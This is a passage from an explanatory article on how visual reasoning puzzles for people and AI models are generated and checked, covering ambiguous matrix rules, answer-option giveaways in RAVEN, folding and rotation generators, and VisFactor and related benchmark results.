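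The tester could also tell people and models which rules are in the set. They would then have no reason to invent rules about white stars, though the ambiguous grid would still be ambiguous. Telling them the rules would also change the task a little, because they would no longer have to work out which kinds of pattern are possible. Koch and colleagues cite earlier results suggesting that a matrix test is still valid when people learn the rules in advance, but this may not be true for models.

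### Checking for a second answer

A program can find rival answers by trying every permitted rule on the finished item:

1. For each attribute, try every rule along the rows and then down the columns.
2. Drop a rule if it fails in either complete row or column, or if it can't fit the two visible cells in the last one.
3. Work out what each remaining rule would put in the missing cell.
4. Keep the item if the remaining rules agree about every attribute that matters, and discard it if they don't.

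With three attributes, five rules and two directions, this takes only 30 tests per item. In the original example, addition fails because two plus three isn't four, and a distribution of three fails because the top row has one, two and three while the middle row has two, three and four. That leaves only the progression. In the ambiguous version, all three rules fit, and each gives a different answer.

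If no rule remains for an attribute, the attribute is only a distraction, and no wrong option should differ from the correct answer in that attribute alone. If the colours in the example varied at random, an option with five black squares and another with five grey squares would both be right, so the program shouldn't offer both.

Suppose the program starts each row at 1, 2 or 3, with a step of 1. Of the 27 combinations of starting numbers, three have a rival answer from addition or a distribution of three: (1, 1, 2), (1, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 3). So if the program picks starting numbers at random, one item in nine will be ambiguous.

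In all three cases, the two complete rows have the same numbers. The program could avoid the problem by never starting those rows at the same number, but it would also lose six combinations that have only one answer. It can keep those six by checking each item instead.

Random variation in an irrelevant feature can also look like a rule. Suppose colour is irrelevant and each cell gets one of three colours at random. A row has a 6/27 chance of containing all three, so both complete rows do about 5% of the time. In two thirds of those cases, the two visible cells in the bottom row have different colours, and the solver will expect the third colour in the gap. About 33 items in every 1,000 would therefore seem to have an unintended colour rule. A larger set of colours makes this rarer, because the rows are less likely to repeat the same three.

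These figures come from simple examples, but *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) measured an error rate for a different kind of puzzle. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to find the change and apply it to a new grid. The program builds each puzzle from a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action such as recolouring them, and it combines only compatible parts. Even so, 6.2% of the puzzles in the first batch either applied the rule inconsistently or had examples that fitted more than one rule. Mondorf and colleagues found these by reviewing every puzzle by hand and then corrected them. Hand review is feasible for a final set of 1,600 puzzles, but hardly for PGM's 1.42 million.

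Generators for other puzzles already use solvers for this purpose. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of generated reasoning problems for language models, includes a solver that counts the solutions to a number grid and stops when it finds a second, because two solutions are enough to make the puzzle ambiguous.

A program can sometimes repair an item instead of discarding it. *Taming the Search Space* (2026) describes a generator for Hitori, a puzzle in which the solver blackens cells until no number appears twice among the white cells of any row or column. If two solutions differ in only two cells, the program adds a duplicate number that rules out one of them. The ambiguous matrix is just as easy to repair, because changing its middle row to two, three and four eliminates both addition and the distribution of three and leaves four as the only answer.

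But a Hitori player knows all the rules, so a solver can prove that a puzzle has one solution. In a matrix puzzle, the player has to find the rules, and a check covers only those the designer thought to include. If the designer leaves out addition, a grid with rows starting at one, one and three will pass, although many people will still notice that one plus two is three. So it makes sense to check items against a longer list of rules than the generator uses.

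For the Open Matrices Item Bank, two students assembled the items with a software tool, and an algorithm then tested whether each item was solvable and contained the intended rules. This test would catch a rotation that a student had left out, but not necessarily an unintended rule that led to a different answer.

### Is a small set of rules too limiting?

With a small set of rules, a program can check every item and a researcher knows what each one requires, but the items are alike. PGM's 29 triples allow at most 25,804 templates of one to four triples, if we ignore whether a rule runs along the rows or down the columns. Its 1.42 million questions therefore average about 55 per template. These templates offer far more variety than a three-level program does, but they are all built from the same five relations.

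Yang and colleagues consider current generators far less varied than human item writers. In PGM and RAVEN, a complicated item is mostly several simple ones combined, and the solver can deal with each attribute separately. Human writers can make one part of a figure depend on another. IMak, a free program by Blum and Holling, is one of the few generators that do this. It moves a dot along a bent line, so the solver has to keep track of the line to know where the dot will go. Human writers can also draw figures in which the obvious way of grouping the parts is wrong.

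Rules also don't capture whether an item makes sense to a person. Yang and Kunda think that in a good item, people see at once that there is a pattern to find, and feel sure when they have found it. A solver program can establish that an item has one answer under its rules, but not that a person would find the answer convincing. For instance, PGM's program can apply an XOR rule to size, but Barrett and colleagues admit that a person might not know what that means.

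François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) raises a more basic objection, which is that a fixed program limits how varied and complex its items can be, and a developer can work out how the program operates and build a system that exploits it. This is a serious worry about PGM and RAVEN, where researchers train models on the generator's own output. Barrett and colleagues found that their best model did much worse on some kinds of unfamiliar item. But Chollet accepts that writing puzzles by hand takes a lot of work, is hard to scale up and may not produce much variety either.

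A designer can find out what a generator is missing by trying to reproduce existing puzzles with it. Wang and Su went through Raven's Advanced test by hand and found several puzzles that their program couldn't make because it lacked the necessary transformations. They believe that their three types of relation would cover these puzzles if somebody added the transformations. Mondorf and colleagues wrote programs for all 160 original hand-made ConceptARC puzzles and confirmed that each gave the right output. Their system is much more flexible than a matrix generator with five rules, but it is the one that needed people to review every puzzle.

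For a test that has to give precise scores, I would start with a small set of rules and add new ones gradually.

Each new rule has to go into the checker too, and the designer should rerun it on the old items, since the new rule may give some of them a second answer. It also helps to show a few people a sample of items and ask them to explain their choices. If someone reaches a different answer through an equally simple rule that isn't on the list, the designer should add that rule to the checker.

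## Can the answer options give the right answer away?

Yes, and the best-known case is RAVEN, the 2019 dataset that uses a grammar to lay out its pictures. Its program made each distractor by changing one attribute of the right answer, and neural networks learned to pick out that answer from the options alone.

Wang and Su's program makes distractors the same way, so that a solver who misses a rule has to guess. But every distractor is then one step away from the right answer, which puts the right answer in the middle of the set.

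### Finding the answer by majority vote

The example matrix in the previous section had five black squares as its answer. These eight options for it follow RAVEN's method:

| Option | Number | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | triangle | black |
| B | 4 | square | black |
| C | 5 | square | light grey |
| D | 5 | square | black |
| E | 6 | square | black |
| F | 5 | circle | black |
| G | 5 | square | dark grey |
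| H | 3 | square | black |

Someone who has never seen the grid can look for the most common value of each attribute among the options. Five options have five shapes each, six have squares and six are black, so they would choose option D, which has five black squares.

Any other distractors that each change one attribute of the right answer would give the same result. The right answer, D, differs from every other option in one attribute, but two distractors that change different attributes differ from each other in two. So D is more like the rest of the set than any distractor is, unless all seven distractors change the same attribute.

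In 2021, two teams, led by Sheng Hu and Yaniv Benny, separately reported that networks given only RAVEN's answer options could still do very well. Yang and Kunda put the accuracies at between just over 70% and more than 90%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among eight options. Some networks did better without the grid than with it. A network can learn to take a vote from tens of thousands of examples, even though nobody programmed it to.

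People can use the same trick, which psychologists call counting. *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ* (Pallentin, Danner and Rummel, 2023) cites an analysis in which counting alone identified the right answer for about half of the puzzles in Raven's Advanced test, and for between 35% and 75% of those in four other matrix tests. So the flaw is not limited to generated puzzles, although a person taking a test of 36 puzzles has much less chance to discover it than a network in training.

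### How I-RAVEN repairs the options

Hu's team kept RAVEN's grids and replaced the options. The new version is called Impartial-RAVEN, or I-RAVEN. For the example, the repair works like this:

1. Start with the right answer, five black squares.
2. Choose three attributes and one wrong value for each, such as four for number, triangle for shape and light grey for colour.
3. Keep or change the number, which gives two options: five black squares and four black squares.
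4. Keep or change the shape in each of those, which gives four options.
5. Keep or change the colour in each of those, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 options.

| Option | Number | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | triangle | light grey |
| B | 5 | square | light grey |
| C | 4 | square | black |
| D | 5 | triangle | black |
| E | 5 | square | black |
| F | 4 | triangle | black |
| G | 5 | triangle | light grey |
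| H | 4 | square | light grey |

Every value now appears four times, so every vote is a tie. Comparing whole options doesn't help either, because each option, including the right answer, E, differs from three others in one attribute, from three in two attributes and from one in all three.

Benny's team made a different repair, RAVEN-FAIR. Its program starts with the right answer, then repeatedly picks any option already in the set and changes one attribute to make a new option, until there are eight. The distractors no longer all have to be made directly from the right answer, but it has had the most chances to be copied. On average, it has about 2.6 direct links to other options, compared with 1.75 for options in general. Yang and Kunda point out that someone who always picked the option with the most links would probably beat chance over many items. This trick is much weaker than the original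 vote, because the first distractor has just as many links on average.

When researchers trained two networks on the repaired options without the grid, accuracy fell below 20%. The repaired puzzles are still solvable with the grid. *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk) lists published I-RAVEN results, the best of which is 98.5%. CoPINet, one of the two networks tested without the grid, gets only 46.1% with it.

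Later researchers have mostly moved to the repaired versions. Małkiński and Mańdziuk build both of their datasets on I-RAVEN, and *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) uses I-RAVEN and an extension with longer rows. A high score on the original RAVEN is weak evidence that a network can reason, unless the network also did well on a repaired version.

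Pallentin and colleagues used a similar idea in the HeiQ, a test of 48 matrix puzzles for people. Its distractors cover the possible combinations of rules applied correctly and incorrectly, so a wrong choice gives some information about which rules a person missed. In the example, someone who picks four black squares has probably missed only the number rule. Every item needs at least two rules, because one rule doesn't give enough combinations, so the test can't include one-rule items, which are the easiest. HeiQ scores correlate at 0.81 with scores on Raven's test.

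### What clues can remain?

Balanced options can still help a solver. A RAVEN item has at least four rules, but the options in a repaired item differ in only three attributes. If size is the same in all eight options, the solver can skip the size rule. Małkiński and Mańdziuk dealt with this in I-RAVEN-Mesh, which adds a pattern of lines to I-RAVEN's figures. At least one wrong option differs from the right answer only in its lines, so the solver has to find the rule for the lines.

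The repair also makes a guess based on partial reasoning more likely to be right. Suppose a solver works out the shape and colour rules in the example but misses the number rule, and so guesses among the options with black squares. The RAVEN-style set has four of these and the repaired set has two, so the repair raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 50%.

The values can be a clue too. Suppose each row starts with one, two or three shapes and gains one at each step, so the right answer always has three, four or five. If the program picks the wrong number at random from the rest of the range one to five, the right number will be the larger of the two in 75% of items. Someone who always guesses among the four options with the larger number will be right about 19% of the time instead of 12.5%. A network could learn this from examples and still score below 20%. An easy fix is to pick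 the wrong number only from three, four and five too.

### Testing a model without the grid

A tester can check for such clues with an options-only control, showing a model the answer options without the grid or the question and measuring how often it still picks the right one. With 1,000 independent items, blind guessing should usually score within about 2 percentage points of 12.5%, so the trick that scores 19% would show up. With 35 items, the margin is 11 points, so the trick probably wouldn't be distinguishable from guessing.

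Prompting a model with only the options isn't enough to rule out clues to the answer, because the model may not have learned to use them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compared prompting with training on MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions with mostly ten options. Given only the options, a small language model scored 23% when prompted and 41% after training, compared with 10% by chance. On MMMU-Pro, which has questions about images, the trained model scored 51% without the image or the question.

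Chandak and colleagues also tested GoldenSwag, a subset of the older text benchmark HellaSwag that another team had selected to reduce such problems. When shown only the options, prompted models did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but a trained model did better, scoring 93% compared with 87%. A designer who checks a repair only by prompting models could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had worked.

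Training a model for this purpose takes little computing time. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, divide a test into five parts, train a model on four of them without the images, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until every question has been used for scoring. This took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for 5,130 questions. Their model reads only text, and the options in a matrix puzzle are pictures, but a puzzle generator already has the attribute values of every option, so a tester can train on those. The tester can also generate separate items for training.

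Generated tests especially need this check, because new items from the same program share the same regularities. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made with the templates of VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding. Its score on the test rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so the model could have made most of its gain without understanding the videos any better. For example, it could have learned that the answer to over half of the test's counting questions is two.

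The control finds only clues that the chosen model learns, so there may be others even if the score is at chance. If the score is high, a model still may not use the clue when it can also see the grid. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to identify what each item depends on by giving models the image alone, the text alone, both or neither. Since the results depend on which models take part, they combine these results with a separate estimate based on the item's content. This is more informative than a single control, but it requires running several models under all four conditions.

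Human reviewers can help find giveaways in single items. *VRIQ* checked its puzzles that use real-world images for options that people could identify without the intended rule. But a reviewer who sees one item at a time is unlikely to notice that the larger number is the right answer in 75% of the items.

### Shuffling the options

Position can also give the answer away, because a model that tends to answer A will do well if A is often right. Shuffling the options easily removes this problem. *VisualSphinx* (2025), a collection of more than 660,000 generated puzzles for training models, includes each of its four-option puzzles four times, with the right answer at A, B, C and D in turn. In a test built this way, a model that always answers A scores exactly 25%.

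A tester could also give credit only when the model answers all four versions correctly, which would lower the success rate of random guessing from 25% to 0.4%. VisFactor, the benchmark based on ETS's tests, also groups questions to make guessing less successful. Testing all four versions takes four times as many model calls for the same number of different puzzles.

Shuffling doesn't affect the majority vote, since the eight options stay the same. Adding more options doesn't necessarily help either. MMLU-Pro expanded an earlier test from four options to ten, which cut the chance score from 25% to 10%. But Chandak and colleagues' trained model, given only the options, scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro (41%) than on the earlier test (39%).

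### Making the model construct the answer

Options can't give the answer away if the test has none, and psychologists already test people this way. In the Open Matrices Item Bank, people build the missing figure by selecting from 20 elements. This allows more than a million possible selections, so a guess is very unlikely to succeed. *Log File Times as Indicators of Structured Figural Matrix Processing* describes other formats, in which people draw the figure by hand or click on the pixels of the empty cell. According to *A Log File Analysis on the Validity of Partial Solutions*, scores are more valid when people work out the answer first than when they eliminate options.

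The easiest way to test a model without answer options is to have it type an answer in fixed fields, such as "number: 5, shape: square, colour: black", which a program can compare with the answer key. The fields show which attributes to consider, but a designer can include some irrelevant ones. If the model answers in its own words, a second model has to decide whether the answer matches the key. Chandak and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems and measured agreement with a rule-based checker on a scale where 1 is perfect. A small matching model scored 0.97, while multiple-choice results scored only 0.26. In most of the multiple-choice errors, the model chose the right option but couldn't produce the answer by itself.

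Constructed answers also make ambiguous items a bigger problem. Camposampiero and colleagues gave models the puzzles as numbers instead of pictures. The models sometimes found valid patterns outside the intended rules, such as relations between the binary codes of the values, so the researchers went back to multiple choice.

Models that produce images can draw the missing figure. *TACIT Benchmark* presents each of its 6,000 puzzles in two formats. In one, the model chooses among five pictures, so random guessing would score about 20%. In the other, it draws the solution, and a program checks the drawing. For a maze, the program traces the path and looks for breaks and crossed walls. For a matrix puzzle, it compares the drawing with the correct tile and requires a structural similarity score of at least 0.997, where identical images score 1. The difference between the two scores should show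 how much better a model is at recognising solutions than at producing them.

That comparison depends on the multiple-choice version being sound, and it may not be. Each matrix distractor in TACIT changes the shape, colour, rotation or count of the right answer. If each of the four distractors changes a different one of these, every right value appears in four of the five options, and the vote that worked on RAVEN will work here too. In two other tasks, the answer is yes or no, shown as a green or red badge, and the only listed kind of distractor is the opposite answer. The right option would then be the only one of its colour. TACIT reports no options-only control and no results from models or people, so these problems are still untested.

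Drawing also adds a skill that the puzzle wasn't meant to test. A model that drew five black squares slightly too far to the left could fall below the 0.997 needed for credit. In *GenPuzzle*, which grades drawn solutions, the best of three image models scored 40.57 out of 100 overall and 30.89 on pattern completion. Some failures came from poor drawing or damage to the rest of the picture. GenPuzzle is more flexible than TACIT about what counts as correct, but it needs an AI judge for ten of its twelve kinds of puzzle. When scores were averaged for each model and kind of puzzle, the best judge differed from humans by 5.68 points on average.

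Typed answers are the better choice for most matrix generators because they require neither drawing skill nor a judge. Testers can also give the model the same items with balanced answer options to compare how well it chooses an answer with how well it produces one.

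## How are rotation, folding and other spatial tasks generated?

A generator for folding or rotation puzzles needs only simple mathematics, mostly reflecting and rotating points. Mistakes tend to come from special cases, such as a hole that misses part of the folded paper or an object that is identical to its mirror image.

### Folding a sheet and punching a hole

Suppose a square sheet has corners at (0, 0) and (8, 8). A program can make a folding item like this:

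1. Choose a fold line and the side of the paper that will move.
2. Reflect that side across the line, and save the outline of the paper before and after the fold.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 for each further fold.
4. Punch a hole somewhere in the folded paper.
5. Undo the folds, starting with the last. At each one, reflect every hole across the fold line, and keep the hole and its reflection wherever there was paper before that fold.

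For example, fold the right half over the left along the line x = 4, which moves each point (x, y) to (8 − x, y). Then fold the bottom half up along y = 4, which moves (x, y) to (x, 8 − y). The paper now covers only the top left quarter, four layers thick. Punch a hole at (1, 7) and unfold:

| Step | Holes |
|---|---|
| Punch | (1, 7) |
| Unfold the bottom half | (1, 7), (1, 1) |
| Unfold the right half | (1, 7), (1, 1), (7, 7), (7, 1) |

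Undoing a fold at most doubles the number of holes, because each hole can gain a reflection. One punch after n folds can therefore make at most 2ⁿ holes, or 4 for two folds and 32 for five.

There can also be fewer holes. A hole on a fold line is its own reflection, so that fold doesn't add another. A fold also adds no hole if the folded part doesn't cover the punched spot. Suppose the second fold brings only the top strip down, along y = 6, and the punch is at (1, 1). Its reflection would be at (1, 11), which is off the sheet, so the opened paper has two holes, at (1, 1) and (7, 1).

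Step 5 has to use the paper's outline at that stage of the folding, because using the original square can give a wrong answer. After the first fold, the paper ends at x = 4. Suppose the next fold turns its right edge inwards along x = 3, and the punch is at (1, 7). The reflection, (5, 7), is inside the original square but beyond the edge of the folded paper. A program that checked only the original square would record four holes, at x = 1, 3, 5 and 7. A real sheet would have two, at x = 1 and 7.

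VisFactor is a benchmark that Yuan and colleagues built from ETS's published tests. Its folding program avoids this mistake by updating the outline, creases and holes after every fold. It picks horizontal, vertical and diagonal fold lines at random. The published test uses one to three folds, and the program can make up to five.

*MentalBlackboard* (Yilmaz, Patel and colleagues, 2026) animates the folding in three dimensions. It divides the sheet into 32 triangles and uses rules to reject folds that real paper couldn't make. Each hole has a shape, size and direction as well as a position, so the program has to reflect the direction too. For example, a hole that points right is reflected across a vertical fold as a hole that points left. The AI model being tested lists all the holes in the opened sheet and gets full credit only if every detail is right. OpenAI's o3 had the best score, 25%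 on a text version.

They also reverse the task, showing the opened sheet and asking for the folds and the first holes. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 10%. This version is harder to mark because different folds can make the same holes. For example, the four holes in the table appear whichever half moves first. According to *Orthogonal Fold & Cut* (2022), you can always fold a rectangular sheet flat so that one punch makes any given set of holes. A scoring program should therefore carry out the model's proposed folds and compare the resulting holes with those in the opened sheet, because only comparing the folds with a stored list would mark some correct answers wrong.

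A program that makes multiple-choice versions should similarly compare each wrong option with the right answer before using it. *Mind the Gap* (Stogiannidis, McDonagh and Tsaftaris, 2025) offers three opened sheets: the right one, one with a hole missing and one that is a mirror image. But folding tends to produce symmetrical patterns. Mirroring the four holes in the table from left to right or from top to bottom gives the same four holes, so the item has two correct options. *SpatialViz-Bench* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) also mirrors holes to make wrong options, but it adds, deletes and moves holes as well, so its program has other edits available when a mirror image matches the right answer.

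### Turning a block figure

For mental rotation, a program can store a figure as a list of cube positions:

1. Put a cube at (0, 0, 0) and add more in straight runs, with a right-angled turn between runs. Start again if the figure runs into itself.
2. To make the match, rotate every position. A quarter turn about the vertical axis, for example, moves (x, y, z) to (−y, x, z).
3. To make the decoy, mirror the figure by changing (x, y, z) to (−x, y, z), then rotate it as well.
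4. Compare the decoy with the original in all 24 rotations. If any of them matches, discard the figure.
5. Draw the figures.

There are 24 rotations because any of a cube's six faces can point up, and the cube can then turn to face four ways. These rotations are enough even if the drawings show angles such as 35 degrees, since two block figures can coincide only when their cubes line up. To compare two figures, the program shifts each so that its lowest x, y and z are all 0, sorts the cubes' positions and checks whether the two lists are identical.

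Without step 4, the answer key will be wrong for any figure with mirror symmetry, because its mirror-image decoy is the same object. For example, a flat L made of four cubes, at (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0), can be turned over to match its mirror image, as can any other flat figure.

Some figures that aren't flat have the same problem, but it is harder to notice. One such figure starts with one cube and adds two to the right, two away from the viewer, two up and two to the left. It has nine cubes and three bends, much like one of Shepard and Metzler's objects. But a mirror set diagonally through the middle bend would swap the two halves, so the figure's mirror image is the same object in another position.

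These cases are common. Suppose a program makes nine-cube figures in this way, with four runs of two cubes and a random direction at each turn. Once the first two runs are in place, there are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to add the other two. One of these returns to the starting cube, which leaves 15 usable figures. Three of those are flat, and two more have the kind of symmetry just described. So if the designer skips step 4, a third of the decoys will be correct matches.

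The rules are different for flat shapes that can't be turned over. In VisFactor's card rotation test, a shape may rotate on the page but not flip, so an L and its mirror image count as different shapes. The program draws random polygons and rejects those with very short sides or sides of nearly equal length, which removes most shapes that are hard to tell from their mirror images.

Stogiannidis and colleagues also used mirrored decoys, but they made their five block figures by hand, which makes symmetry easy to check but leaves little variety. Most models scored near chance. GPT-4o scored 20% on the harder set, which has four options.

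The drawing can also cause errors when the geometry is right, because one cube may hide another. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes BedBench, whose generator shows each figure of 10 to 15 blocks from two opposite sides. The program rejects a figure if removing some block would barely change either outline, since a solver might be unable to tell that the block is there. In a later audit, the researchers found only one figure with a block that was invisible in both views, and excluding that figure changed the models' scores by at most one percentage point.

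### Could these be the same cube?

VisFactor's cube comparison test needs a more complicated check. Each question shows two cubes with a different letter, number or symbol on every face, and only three faces of each are visible. The solver has to decide whether they could be the same cube.

Suppose the first cube has A on top, B in front and C on the right. The second has A on top, C in front and D on the right. If you turn the first cube so that its right face comes to the front, C is in front and a hidden face appears on the right. That face could be D, so these may be the same cube, as long as the A on top has also turned 90 degrees. But if the second cube has A on top, D in front and C on the right, the cubes must be different, because A and C are where they were before and the front should still be B.

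The program tries the second cube in all 24 orientations. It rejects an orientation if a face visible in both views would need two different symbols, if its symbol is turned the wrong way, or if one symbol would have to be on two faces. If it rejects all 24, the cubes are different. It also allows for symbols that look the same after a turn. A plus sign looks the same after a quarter turn, so its direction can't show that two cubes differ.

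*A Qualitative Model to Reason about Object Rotations* (2026) reports that the original paper test had 21 pairs, a three-minute limit and the same rule against repeating a symbol. Without that rule, the answer would always be "same", because the second picture could show the three faces hidden in the first.

### How VisFactor scores its tests

Yuan and colleagues first posted VisFactor in 2025 and revised it in 2026 with newer models. It uses 20 of the 72 subtests in ETS's kit. They left out four that require drawing, three that require listening, and 45 that work as text alone, on which GPT-5.5 already scored 82.9%. The 20 include rotation and folding, finding a shape hidden in a pattern, recognising incomplete drawings, and remembering pictures and maps. The researchers scanned the questions and shortened the instructions so that models wouldn't fail merely because the wording was long.

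Many of the original questions are easy to guess, since they have two or five possible answers. VisFactor therefore gives credit only when a model answers a whole group of related questions correctly:

| Test | What the model must get right | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Paper folding | Yes or no for each of five opened sheets | 3.13% |
| Card rotations | Eight judgements about the same card | 0.39% |
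| Cube comparisons | Four wordings of the same question | 6.25% |
| Map planning | The route in both directions | 1% |

For the cubes, two wordings state that they match and two state that they don't, so a model that always answers yes gets no credit. Across the 20 tests, grouping lowers the average chance level from 22.47% to 2.89%.

It also lowers the scores of test-takers who aren't guessing. GPT-5.5 got 88.1% of the individual card judgements right, but got all eight right in only 50% of the groups. If its errors had been spread at random, it would have got about 0.881⁸ ≈ 36% of the groups fully right, so the errors were concentrated on particular cards.

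University students averaged 78.8% on a sample of the same questions, scored the same way. The best of the 39 models, GPT-5.5, scored 55.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.0%. The gap varied a lot between tests. On cube comparisons, students got 98.3% and GPT-5.5 got 57.1%. On a test of following tangled lines to find a path, students got 55% and GPT-5.5 got none right.

Even the students scored only 63.3% on paper folding, while participants in Wang and colleagues' study scored 93.75% on generated folding puzzles with ordinary answer options. The puzzles and participants differed, but grouping probably explains part of the gap. Grouping also means that a VisFactor score can't be read like a score on a normal multiple-choice test.

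### Easy, normal and hard sets

Yuan and colleagues used their generators for 12 of the tests to make a normal set with the same settings as the published questions, and easier and harder sets with, for example, smaller or larger grids and fewer or more folds. Two models took all three:

| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, average of 12 tests | 73.6% | 60.4% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1, average of 12 tests | 28.9% | 23.2% | 22.0% |
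| GPT-5.5, paper folding | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5, hidden figures | 93.8% | 25% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5, cube comparisons | 40.5% | 35.7% | 35.7% |

GPT-5.5's average score fell steadily as the difficulty setting rose, and it never did better on a harder set of the same test. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their settings control difficulty. This is fair for paper folding, but the settings' effect varied widely between tests. The hidden figures test alone accounted for more than two fifths of the drop from easy to normal, while the cube comparison settings made hardly any difference.

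GPT-4.1's average barely changed from the normal to the hard setting, and its score rose on some tests. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a floor effect, meaning the model was too weak for harder questions to lower its score much further. A designer who tested the settings only on GPT-4.1 might have concluded that they didn't work.

The normal sets don't match the published tests in difficulty either, despite having the same settings. GPT-5.5 scored 57.1% on the published cube comparisons and 35.7% on the generated ones. On a test of finding a simple pattern inside a larger one, its score rose from 70% on the published questions to 98.8% on the generated ones. The students answered the published questions, so their 78.8% can't be fairly compared with GPT-5.5's 60.4% on the normal sets.

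### The same test in pictures and in text

A generator stores the whole puzzle as data, so it can also output it as text. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2025) does this for SPACE, a benchmark of 15 tasks based on classic experiments with people and animals. In five tasks, the model sees a video of a walk through a building or maze-like space and must then estimate directions and distances, choose the right map, retrace the route or find a shortcut. The other ten cover shapes, small layouts and short-term memory, including mental rotation, mazes and fitting pieces into a square.

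All but one of the 15 tasks have a text version, in which a grid of characters or words replaces the picture. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024), the preprint of the same paper, includes a mental rotation prompt with a small grid of words such as "site" and "list". The task is to choose which of four grids is the same one rotated and not mirrored.

The picture and text versions of a task aren't always equally hard. The picture version of mental rotation uses three-dimensional block figures, while the text version uses flat grids and only a few possible turns. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that this task, the piece-fitting task and a task about line angles are substantially easier in text. They consider the two versions of the other tasks closely matched.

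One of those is spatial addition, in which the solver combines two grids of dots by simple rules. GPT-4o scored 40.5% with pictures and 93.5% with text, while people scored 98% with both. So GPT-4o could mostly follow the rules but had trouble with the pictures. It did poorly on mental rotation in both forms, scoring 33.3% with pictures and 41.9% with text, compared with 78.5% and 90% for people. Guessing would give 25%.

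On the ten smaller tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average with pictures, 43.8%, and GPT-4o had the best with text, 65.2%. All the models were close to chance on the tasks that used a first-person video. These were the leading models of 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Results from newer models

Models released since GPT-5.5 have done very well on some spatial tasks and badly on others. *RoTA-Bench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows a model an object and a target outline, and the model has to rotate the object, one turn at a time, until its outline matches. GPT-5.6 Sol did best of nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, and solved 17% of the 100 test tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved none. Twenty undergraduates made 400 attempts in total, and all were successful.

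The generator starts with the object in the right position and applies 6 to 16 random turns of 30 degrees. Reversing those turns always solves the item, so the low scores don't come from unsolvable items. To allow for symmetry, any position counts as correct if its outline overlaps the target closely enough. A simple program that always chose the turn that immediately improved the overlap most solved 39% of items, more than twice as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike the models, however, the program could try all 24 possible turns before choosing one.

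In *Agentic AI with Structured CoT for Enhancing AI's Spatial Intelligence*, Monjoree and Yan (2026) gave GPT-5.6 a published rotation test of 30 questions. Adding labelled axes to the pictures and telling the model to follow set reasoning steps improved its results considerably. The steps alone helped only a little, and the model still had notable difficulty with rotations.

GPT-6 Astra did much better in *FlowBench* (2026), whose questions cover positions and distances in a scene after an imagined change. With real photographs, it beat people in every category. On questions such as which object is closer, it scored 94.2% and people scored 87.2%. On questions about whether an object is within a set distance, it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough. With simulated scenes, people still did better than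 any model that had no special training.

Judging distances in a photograph and rotating an object precisely over many steps are different skills, and a model's score on one poorly predicts its score on the other. It would therefore be wrong to say that current models can't reason about space, or that they now do it as well as people.

### What is hard to generate?

Yuan and colleagues found eight of their 20 tests hard to reduce to settings in a program, and have no generator for them. The reasons probably differ from test to test. One test involves judging whether a diagram of overlapping circles correctly relates groups such as desks, furniture and pencils, so a generator would need reliable facts about many groups of things. Another involves remembering where buildings are on a map, so a generator would need a large supply of distinct building drawings. A third involves finding the rule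 that the figures in a group share, and a program could make such items only from rules that somebody had written.

Some of the eight would probably just take more work to generate. The surface development test shows a flat pattern that folds into a solid object and asks which edges meet. For a cube, which is simpler, *Unfolding Spatial Cognition* (Li, Bigverdi and colleagues, 2025) already has a program that folds six connected squares one at a time and reports an error if two faces overlap or separate. A program can also easily compute reflections, but the paper leaves them out of its other three-dimensional puzzles because people couldn't readily see where the mirror was.

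Questions about machines with moving parts are harder to generate. Wang and colleagues generated 11 of their 12 tasks with code but wrote the questions about gears and other mechanisms by hand. A program that joined parts at random would often make a machine that jams or couldn't exist, and ruling those out requires simulating how the parts push on each other.

Puzzles with several pieces can also have unintended solutions. In VisFactor's form board test, the solver picks which of five pieces fill a shape. The program cuts the shape into three, four or five pieces, and makes any wrong pieces by cutting up one of the right ones. It rejects a wrong piece with the same area as an existing piece. Yuan and colleagues say this prevents a second solution, but if both halves of a right piece were among the five, they would fit together in its place. Five pieces form only 26 sets of two or more, so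 a program could list the sets with the right total area and test whether each one fills the shape.

Yuan and colleagues chose code over an image model for their generated tests, although an image model could draw buildings or machines more easily. A program that draws a ten-cube figure has the position of every cube and can work out the answer from them. An image model might draw nine cubes or put a bend in the wrong place, so somebody would have to inspect each picture. The risk is smaller when the answer doesn't depend on exact geometry. Yuan and colleagues did use image models to draw pictures such as a horse on the moon for a side experiment on remembering which number goes with which picture.

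## What makes a generated puzzle harder?

People usually find a matrix puzzle harder when it has more rules, when the rules are less obvious, or when they have to remember more while they work. Folding puzzles tend to get harder with each fold. Designers normally base a generator's complexity level on one or two of these features, which can often explain about half or more of the variation in difficulty between items. But a level that predicts difficulty for people may not predict it for AI models.

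### Rules, steps and memory

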